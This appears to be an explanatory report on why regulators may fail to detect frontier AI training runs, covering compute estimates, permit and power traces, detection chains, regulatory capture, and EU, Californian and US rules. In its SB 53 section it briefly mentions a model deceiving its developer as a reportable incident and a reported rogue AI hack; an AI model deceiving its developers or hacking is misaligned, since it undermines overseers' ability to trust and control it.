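# Why a regulator with legal powers might still miss frontier AI training: capacity, capture and willingness

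## What would a regulator have to notice?

A frontier training run is the computation that produces an AI model at or near the current limit of AI ability. It uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. According to *AI data centers*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, the sites that house such chips use as much power as small cities, and the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years.

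Governments have some contact with almost every part of frontier AI training. They issue the building permits, regulate the electricity supply and can often demand to see a company's books. Some have also begun to attach legal duties to training runs above a set size, such as 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. An agency with all of these powers may still not know that a particular run is taking place. Perhaps nobody recorded the evidence, or the office that holds it never passed it on. Perhaps the official who read it mistook it for something else, or understood it and had reasons not to act. Choosing between these explanations requires some idea of what a run physically is and what evidence it leaves.

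### Training, inference and FLOP

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces. Training sets these parameters. Chips process a batch of text as tokens (fragments of words), predict what comes next, compare the prediction with the real text, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Inference means running the finished model. The chips compute an answer to a user's question without changing the parameters.

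The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a rate, used to measure the speed of a chip or data centre.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model. A forward pass, in which the model makes its guess, costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the backward pass, which works out the corrections, costs about twice as much. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) adds these up to the standard rule:

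training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Inference uses only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

The other way is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed, and utilisation, the share of that peak reached in practice. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, a peak of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format that most frontier runs appear to use. At an assumed 40% utilisation, 100,000 of these chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days, and 10,000 would need nearly five months. An outsider who knows how many chips a site has still needs the running time and the utilisation, and utilisation is hard to guess. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two much smaller models,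 includes a calculation of this kind for the EU AI Act. The developers estimated that training the larger model took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, using utilisation figures they had measured while training the smaller one. A regulator would not have their logs, and a flat assumption of 30% would have given less than half that total.

The line between training and inference has also become harder to draw. When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pretraining, the long pass through text described above, made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now rely more on a second stage, reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The model produces many attempts at a task, and the training process reinforces the successful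 ones. The chips run inference to produce these attempts, even though the purpose is training. Erben and colleagues say that training text written by other models causes the same confusion.

### The traces and who holds them

A training run leaves traces long before it starts, because someone has to buy the chips and put up a building for them. The table shows who usually holds records of these steps, though this differs between countries.

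| Trace | Who normally holds the record | What it can indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Chip makers, resellers and cloud firms; customs and export-control agencies when chips cross a border | Who owns how much computing power |
| Construction | Local planning and building offices | Location, size and timetable of a site |
| Electricity and cooling | Utilities and grid operators; air-quality and water regulators | Power capacity, and whether the site is running |
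| Network equipment | Suppliers and the site's operator | Whether many chips can work on one job |
| Spending | Banks, auditors and tax offices; the securities regulator if the firm sells shares to the public | The scale of the effort |
| Staff | The employer; tax and immigration offices | Who is building models, and who could report a violation |
| Company records | The developer and its cloud provider | What the chips were doing |

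Frontier AI development leaves a large spending trail. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In October the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission so that it could sell shares. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that, of the $8.9 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of the year, most went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. A securities regulator therefore has a document showing that Anthropic does a great deal of computing besides serving customers. But the research and development figure combines training runs with experiments, and it arrived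 almost four months after the period it covers.

Permits are more timely and more local. Data centres usually need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators, and Epoch AI uses the number and capacity of those generators to help estimate a site's power. It also draws on a tax agreement for a single Texas campus. Even one site can fall under more than one jurisdiction. TechSpot describes an xAI data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, whose gas turbines are across the border in Mississippi.

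Company records would be the most direct evidence of how a developer uses its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each developer keep a database of all its computing jobs, with the chip-hours each one used and a label such as research or external inference. A regulator with access to this database would have much less to infer, but it would depend on the company to fill it in honestly.

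### Four different things to miss

Work on international AI agreements separates finding computers from determining what they are being used for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as distinct violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes a similar division and notes that many of its methods would also serve domestic regulation. A domestic regulator needs a finer division, because it can be wrong about whether a site exists, whether training is happening there, how large the run is, or what legal duty follows.

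**The site.** *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had located only 15% of them at specific facilities. Coverage has since grown. Epoch AI put its database's coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI works mostly from public sources and covers the whole world, so a government with its own permit files should do better in its own country.

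Officials may know about a site but not notice the training there, because they take it for ordinary cloud hosting. Epoch AI notes that the same buildings can be used for experiments, training and inference, and estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A large site is therefore not proof of a frontier training run. Power use can offer a clue. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power draw rises and falls about once a second, a regular pattern that inference lacks. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that a meter taking at least two readings a second could detect this pattern, but the study used simulated power data, and other machinery with a similar cycle can cause false alarms.

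A regulator would have to notice the size of a training run, but developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. An agency estimating compute from outside could therefore know the developer, building and month of a run and still place it on the wrong side of a threshold.

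Even a correct compute total doesn't establish whether a legal duty applies. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that can generate text and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train would normally count as general-purpose, but one that can only transcribe speech would not, as PPC Land reported. The rules for counting compute also affect the outcome, since a run may exceed a threshold only if the total includes reinforcement learning or the production of synthetic text. A regulator can use satellite images to find an unknown building, but not to resolve these questions.

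### From a trace to a response

Between the evidence and any action lies what can be called a detection chain:

1. Someone records the trace.
2. The record reaches the agency responsible for AI.
3. Someone there interprets it correctly.
4. The agency acts on it.

A county air-quality office might receive a permit application for sixty diesel generators. Someone has to send it to a national AI agency that the county clerk may never have heard of. An analyst there must estimate how much computing that much backup power implies, connect the site with a developer, and suspect a training run. Then somebody has to send a letter or demand the logs. The technical literature deals mainly with the early steps. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detecting a violation, and Wasil and colleagues leave the response to future research.

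A chain of steps like this can often fail even when each step usually works. If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, all four succeed in about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the government perfects one step, say by making every county forward every permit, the figure rises only to about 51%. Raising all four steps to 90% would bring it to about 66%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rates for AI regulators.

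A training run leaves many traces, which makes it easier to detect. Three independent chains, each with a 41% chance of catching a run, would together catch about 79% of runs. But the permit, the electricity record and the customs form are likely to reach the same analyst and the same director. If the three chains share those last two steps, the figure falls to about 61%. A fourth or fifth trace would barely raise it, because the two shared steps cap the total at 64%.

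The multiplication also treats the steps as independent, and they are not. One unwilling superior can drop a reporting requirement, leave a data-sharing agreement unsigned, keep the engineer's post vacant and hold back the letter. If that person cuts the chance of success at every step from 80% to 50%, the agency catches about 6% of runs, and perfecting any single step raises that only to 12.5%. An average can hide this. If an agency's success rate per step is 95% under a keen director and 65% under a reluctant one, and each is in charge half the time, the average is still 80%. But the agency would catch about 81% of runs under the keen director and 18% under the reluctant one.

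### Capacity, capture and willingness

Most of the reasons why a chain breaks fall under three terms. Regulatory capacity is the staff, skills, money, data and computing an agency has for its task. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency is steered towards the interests of the industry it oversees and away from the public's. Willingness is whether officials and their political superiors want to look for violations and act on them.

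An invented case shows how hard it can be to tell lack of capacity, capture and unwillingness apart. A country requires developers to notify its AI agency before any training run above 10^26 FLOP. In March the agency receives a grid operator's report showing that a developer has taken over most of a large campus and that the load there has jumped. Nobody at the agency writes to the developer. The developer finishes its training run in June without having notified the agency.

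Perhaps the agency's only engineer had resigned in January, and the lawyer who opened the report mistook the campus for a cloud-hosting business. In that case, the agency missed the training itself because it lacked the capacity to recognize it.

In another version of the case, the engineer still works at the agency and raises the alarm. Her director spent his career in the industry and still takes hard technical questions to old colleagues at the firms. They tell him that the training is exploratory research and that the law was never meant to cover such work, and he sincerely agrees. The agency knows about the training but, because of capture, fails to recognise that the legal duty applies to it.

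In the last version, the director shared the engineer's view and drafted a letter. The ministry asked him to wait because it was about to announce a second phase of the campus, with several thousand jobs. By June there was no point in sending the letter. The agency had seen what was happening but was unwilling to act.

An auditor who checked only the agency's outgoing mail could not tell the three versions apart, because the agency sends no letter in any of them. More engineers would have helped only in the first version, since in the other two the engineer was already right.

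Real cases will be harder to classify because one cause can lead to another. A captured agency is usually unwilling to look for frontier training, but a government can be just as reluctant without industry pressure, for instance because it fears falling behind a rival country. A shortage of engineers can also be deliberate, since a legislature that dislikes a law can leave it in force but refuse to fund the staff to enforce it.

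## Which governments must be told about a training run?

A company that starts a very large training run in December 2026 has to tell the European Commission if it means to offer the model in Europe. It does not have to tell the US government, although most of the leading developers are American. California's government will learn about the model when the company releases it, and only if training took more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold.

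So the case of a regulator that has the legal powers and still misses a training run would arise mostly in Europe. An American agency could miss one because no law requires anyone to report it. The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Training compute covered | When the government hears | Who calculates the compute | What officials can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of the developer reaching the threshold or learning that it will | The developer | Documents and the model, including source code |
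| California's SB 53 (New York's RAISE Act is similar) | Above 10^26 FLOP | At release, with separate reports on incidents and internal use | The developer | Only what the developer submits or publishes |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Before and during training | The developer | Only what the developer submitted |
| US accord of September 2026 | No threshold | No notice of training runs | Nobody | Nothing; the companies hire their own auditors |

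### The European duty to notify

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could do serious harm across the EU, for instance to public health or safety. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this class. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will.

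It matters a great deal which of these moments starts the two-week notice period. A run on 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation passes 10^25 FLOP after about a day and a half. If the developer then took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the notice would arrive on about the fifteenth day, when the run had already reached 10^26 FLOP. But according to the Act's preamble, developers allocate computing in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. A developer that takes the rule seriously should therefore notify the Commission before the run starts or soon afterwards.

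A duty like this means fewer steps to detect a training run, because the developer records the evidence and sends it to the right office, and no analyst has to work backwards from a permit for diesel generators. The drawback is that the developer also produces the figures, including the training compute and training time that the Act requires it to keep in its technical documentation.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers. The office can demand technical documentation and other information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model directly, with access to source code. It can order a developer to comply, to reduce a risk or, in the extreme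 case, to withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion.

The office can use these powers only on a developer or model it already knows about. Officials can ask a well-known company how much compute it used, and fine it for a misleading answer. The powers do not let them enter a data centre, although they could presumably demand its job logs. If a developer fails to notify, the Act lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative, but only after someone has noticed the model.

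The office also has to decide when to ask companies for information. In May 2026, before the powers took effect, Christoph wrote that the office could either send requests to every company that had signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, or wait for a specific failure. Routine requests look much better for finding an unreported run, because an office that waits for a failure will mostly learn about models that are already in use.

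The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission had more staff working on that law than the AI Office has.

The Act also leaves a gap that asking would not close. Its duties fall on companies that put a model on the European market. It excludes research and development before that point, and its preamble also exempts, with some conditions, a model used purely for a developer's internal processes. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, lists three such models, which Anthropic had in August, September and November 2026 and had not released. The November model scored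 well above any the company was selling. A developer that intends to sell such a model in Europe should still notify the Commission during training. If it trains the model only to speed up its own research, it can argue that it does not have to.

### What California and New York learn

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to train one, so the law covers a company from the first day of the run.

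But the law's reporting provisions don require the company to announce that day. Its main public duty arises when it deploys the model, which means making it available for others to use. It must then publish a transparency report with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar details. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. None of the required reports has to state training compute, so a Californian official could read them all and still not know how large any of the runs had been.

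Large developers must privately send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. California goes further than the EU here because the duty covers models that nobody outside the company can use. However, the duty arises only once the developer has a model to assess, and the state receives only a summary of the company's own findings.

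Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident report could reveal a model the state did not know about. But loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, unless the event fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI's AI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

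*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is named after the approach behind SB 53, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and may pass them to other parts of government, but the reporting provisions do not let it demand logs or inspect a data centre. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to strengthen its means of evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

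Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to *The new frontier*, an article from IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The amendment followed in March 2026 and brought the act into line with California's. 机器之心 gives the New York act's threshold as 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. When Hochul signed the original act, she announced a 72-hour limit, an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and a start date of 1 January 2027. On that timetable, New York has no duty in force in December 2026.

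Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. States can use these laws to learn how a company manages risk, as intended, but the laws are a poor way to find out that a training run is under way.

### The US federal duty and its voluntary successors

The US once imposed a reporting duty closer to Europe's, and in one respect it was stronger. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including those they were still planning. They also had to describe how they protected the finished model from theft and share the results of safety tests.

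The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a sufficiently large computing cluster to report its location and total computing capacity. The threshold was 10^20 FLOP/s at a single site, with fast connections between the machines. That is 50,000 H100 chips at the peak speed used earlier. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Officials would therefore have had lists of both sites and training runs to compare. If a company reported a cluster of this size but no training, they could have asked what the chips were being used for. Neither the EU's notification duty nor SB 53 gives officials that check. The check would still have been limited, because a company could truthfully answer that it was using the chips to serve customers, and the government relied solely on the company's own account of how much compute a run had used.

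Regular reporting under this system never started. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, proposed collecting the reports every quarter. They would also have had to cover activity planned for the next six months. BIS had not made the rule final when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

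The measures since then have been voluntary. Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets companies choose whether to cooperate. In September the White House reached an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic that contained four commitments but no deadlines. The parties added deadlines in December, which Stan (2026) describes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

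None of these deadlines is for telling the government about a training run. The auditors might learn of one, but the accord sets no deadline for their work, and each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditors. The pledges also cover only the six signatories, which leaves out new developers and established ones that did not sign.

The federal government knows something of what frontier AI companies are doing, because their executives meet its officials and sometimes publish their plans. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心. A regulator would want to know this in advance, but no federal rule required Amodei to disclose it. The administration has opposed states' efforts to write such rules, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis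 by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Congress is still debating its own bills.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Even if the federal duty had survived, it might not have applied to some of the most capable models of 2026. Most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed that some of the models below that level had advanced the frontier.

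Public figures at the time were far larger. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that this was about a hundredth of the 10^27 or so associated with leading models. The 10^27 figure may be right for some developers' models, but an official who assumed it for all of them would have overestimated the compute behind most of the year's Claude models more than tenfold, and would have thought that SB 53 covered models it did not.

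SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning toward the total. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that its figures include the training done after pretraining, so these models seem to be below the threshold when counted by the law's method. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" leaves room for exceptions. He guesses that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26.

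A frontier model can fall below the threshold without any concealment, usually because training methods have improved. The threshold is a fixed amount of computation, but the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. In a rough example, Nesov supposes that the model Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that methods found since then make training about three times as efficient. A developer could then match it with about 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 applies only above that figure, so one more small improvement would put an equally capable model outside the law. Both of his inputs are guesses, but the same would happen with any fixed threshold if methods improved for long enough.

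机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it placed no limits on the speed of its own research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the link between a model's ability and the size of the run that produced it has weakened.

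The duties apply to models, and a company's computing budget covers much besides training any one of them. Imagine a developer that uses 10^27 FLOP in a year. It spends 40% on experiments and 20% on having existing models write training text, and divides the rest equally among five new models, so each takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications, and does not mention experiments or text written by other models. On a plain reading, none of the five is a frontier model, even though the company used ten times the threshold that year.

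A model can also cross the threshold with few outward signs. Because later modifications count, a model that starts at 8 × 10^25 operations and then has two rounds of reinforcement learning at 1.5 × 10^25 each ends up at 1.1 × 10^26. The second round makes it a frontier model in law, even though that round is much smaller than the original run and might look like routine maintenance. If the developer had no other model of that size, the second round also makes it a frontier developer.

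The lower European threshold helps with some of this. The model in the earlier worked example took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer would have to notify the Commission but would have no duty to California, and the same is true for the developers of the five imaginary models. In December 2026, a regulator in Sacramento could know everything about such a run and correctly conclude that no duty applied, so more engineers or better meters would not change the outcome.

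### The case for keeping a compute threshold

Compute thresholds can still be useful if they decide only where officials look first. Heim and Koessler argue for this limited role in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). In their view, passing the threshold should trigger a notification and further scrutiny, such as model tests, and the results should help determine what the developer has to do. They also expect regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures.

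The best reason to keep compute in the rules is that a developer can estimate it from its plans, before a training run begins. The main alternatives require at least a partly trained model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers can measure that only once pretraining is under way. Tests of ability come later still, so if the duty to report depended on them, a government could learn about a finished model but could hardly get notice of a run.

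Pretraining loss can also misrank models by capability. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many tests. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss but scored 137, while o3, which had gone through more reinforcement learning, scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers do not pay for it. Compute is harder to disguise because other companies have records of the chips and electricity.

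Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 FLOP would cover more of these models, and Anthropic has asked for this since June 2026. The objection is that it would also cover many models that nobody needs to worry about. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Outsiders' overestimates of training compute may have inflated such forecasts, but even a hundred models would be a lot for a small office to evaluate. Reading a hundred short notifications would be much less work, so the office's workload would depend on whether the threshold triggers a notification or a full investigation.

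Sacks thinks the cost of complying with a compute threshold of 10^25 would burden small developers and so favour the richest laboratories. A revenue test would answer much of this objection. SB 53 already reserves its more demanding duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, and a legislature could lower the compute threshold for those companies alone. The remaining risk would be small, well-equipped developers with little revenue, which are also the ones officials are least likely to know about.

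California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify it. A definition based on compute does well on the first criterion. Outside verification looks harder, since Kaplan's disclosure showed that outsiders, who had been estimating the training compute of Claude models for years, had usually put it too high.

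## Can permits and electricity records reveal a training run?

Outsiders have been much better at finding AI data centres than at working out what developers do inside them. A government that relies on permit files and electricity records has much the same problem, because these documents often omit who is using the chips and almost never show whether the chips are training a model.

### The case that a run is too big to miss

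Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which covers 875 acres, will cost about $32 billion, and had around 3,000 workers in July 2025. They work for many firms, and vetting them all is hard. The chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI finds the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project misleading because a project like this would be much harder to keep secret.

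There are also few companies to watch. Around a dozen own enough computing power for a frontier model, according to the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. These companies can't build quietly, because they need so much money. Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP, double its earlier share. The sites are also getting easier to see. The power capacity of the largest one has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI.

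The argument is convincing about buildings and their owners. An American official could probably list in an afternoon the companies that could be training a frontier model, and then ask them. The argument is less convincing about tenants, since some leading developers rent their chips. Anthropic is publicly known to use Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest known site by power, but for many other sites the deal between owner and developer is secret.

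### How Epoch AI maps data centres

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements, other databases and satellite images. When its researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because of their similarity to an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre, they also came across an Amazon one and a Microsoft one nearby.

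Analysts often estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They count the cooling units, estimate each one's capacity from the number and size of its fans, and adjust for heat from other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, from which they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure. Unless the company has disclosed the type of chip, they then infer it from the owner's recent purchases.

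Epoch AI expects its estimates of a site's computing power capacity, in megawatts, to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site estimated at 100 MW would usually have between 71 and 140 MW. Some errors have been larger. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an implausible figure for its size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

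The database grew from 13 sites in November 2025 to 96 a year later. Epoch AI added about ten of those sites after September, but coverage rose only two percentage points, to the 46% given earlier. One reason is that the world total keeps growing. Another may be that many of the missing sites are small, since sites below 100 MW get less press attention and are harder to spot.

Satellite images can also show that a company's account of its progress is wrong. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, follows the construction of a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel was probably only nearing completion in August. Images show much less once a site opens.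 According to the report, the remaining signs of activity may be little more than parked vehicles, which suggest only that staff are at work.

### From megawatts to FLOP

Suppose an official knows only that a site draws 100 MW. An H100 needs about 1.4 kW, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, so the site could run about 71,000 of them. As a rough check, FAS puts Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, at 200,000 chips and 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip.

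If all the chips worked on one training run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. This figure uses the H100's peak speed for 8-bit numbers, as in the earlier examples. The H100 is half as fast in the older 16-bit format, so the total would be 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Newer chips change the answer again. Epoch AI converts each site's capacity into the number of H100s that would match its peak speed, so its figures for Abilene and New Carlisle show how much computing current chips provide per megawatt. The last two rows of the table apply those ratios to a 100 MW site. They assume that the whole site uses 30% more power than its computing equipment, the average for sites in the database.

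| Chips at the 100 MW site | Equivalent number of H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 71,000 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 41 |
| H100, 8-bit | 71,000 | 4.4 × 10^26 | 20 |
| Amazon chips, as at New Carlisle | 61,000 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 24 |
| Newer Nvidia chips, as at Abilene | 95,000 | 5.9 × 10^26 | 15 |

The largest total is 2.7 times the smallest, even if the official accepts the 40% utilisation and the 90 days. This range hardly matters for the European threshold, because a twentieth of the site could pass 10^25 FLOP in 90 days with any of these chips. It matters more for California's higher threshold. If the developer used a quarter of the site for training and the rest to serve customers, the training would use between 0.6 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the official could not tell whether the law applied.

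Electricity records are more useful for ruling out frontier training. A site drawing 1 MW could not reach even 10^25 FLOP in 90 days with any of the chips in the table. But developers can spread a training run over several sites, so one site's power draw may be only part of the total.

At a large site, the electricity bill doesn't show whether any training took place. A site that draws 100 MW for 90 days uses 216,000 MWh, whatever the chips are doing. At the same utilisation, the H100s in the second row could instead produce about 10^15 tokens for users of a 200-billion-parameter model. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the power needs of training and inference as comparable in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*. Wasil and colleagues think energy readings can reasonably approximate a site's computing, but are coarse and may catch only large violations.

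### Which office holds which record

In the United States, the relevant records are spread over at least five kinds of organisation. A local planning office decides whether a building is allowed on a piece of land, and its files may include blueprints and the number of buildings. An air-quality agency assesses generators and turbines only as sources of pollution. The electricity utility delivers the power and bills for it, so it knows the most about the site's consumption. A state utility commission examines the utility's contract, mainly to see whether other customers would pay for the data centre.

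The grid operator forecasts demand across a whole region and relies on utilities to tell it about large new customers. For example, FirstEnergy, a utility company active in six states, told PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern US, about 34 data centres and seven industrial sites for PJM's next forecast (*Large Load Adjustment Request Summary*, 2025).

None of these organisations has a duty to ask whether a customer will train AI models, because the answer would rarely affect its decision. A diesel generator causes the same pollution whether it backs up a training run or a chatbot. Grid operators come closest to having a reason to ask, since a sudden change in a data centre's consumption can disturb the grid. In July 2026, according to Mughees and colleagues, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia disconnected more than 3 GW of data centre load, the largest such event on record.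 An operator that wants to prevent another one needs to know how each site's consumption varies, but it has no particular reason to share that information with an AI agency.

Even an agency that collected all these files would have trouble searching them. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025), an NBC News investigation, quotes the head of a Minnesota environmental group who found that cities' environmental reviews often avoid the words "data center". Some cities use a review process meant for smaller projects, such as a strip mall or an office park. In Farmington, planning had gone on for six months before residents knew what the project was.

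The files also include projects that may never be built. Blumenthal (2026), in *Letters from Ranking Member Blumenthal to Public Utility Commissions*, mentions proposals without real plans for enough power, water or network connections, which property researchers call "fake" data centres. The senator also complains that complicated ownership and financing have made it hard to tell who owns data centres and how big they are. One of his examples is Meta's gigawatt-scale Hyperion project, for which the company turned to the investment firm Blue Owl Capital.

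### Code names and blacked-out contracts

Even an official who has the relevant records may not be free to share them. Companies often require local governments to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before they will discuss a data centre. Developers want to keep the identities of potential tenants, the financing terms and the engineering designs confidential (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*). An AI agency would most want to know the tenant's identity.

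These agreements are common. NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that in most cases local officials had signed an NDA and dealt with an apparent shell company. The sociologist Eric Bonds found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 cases in Virginia. In Minnesota, eight cities, two counties and at least one state agency have signed them, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune. One developer emailed the city of North Mankato to ask for an NDA, and the city agreed five minutes later.

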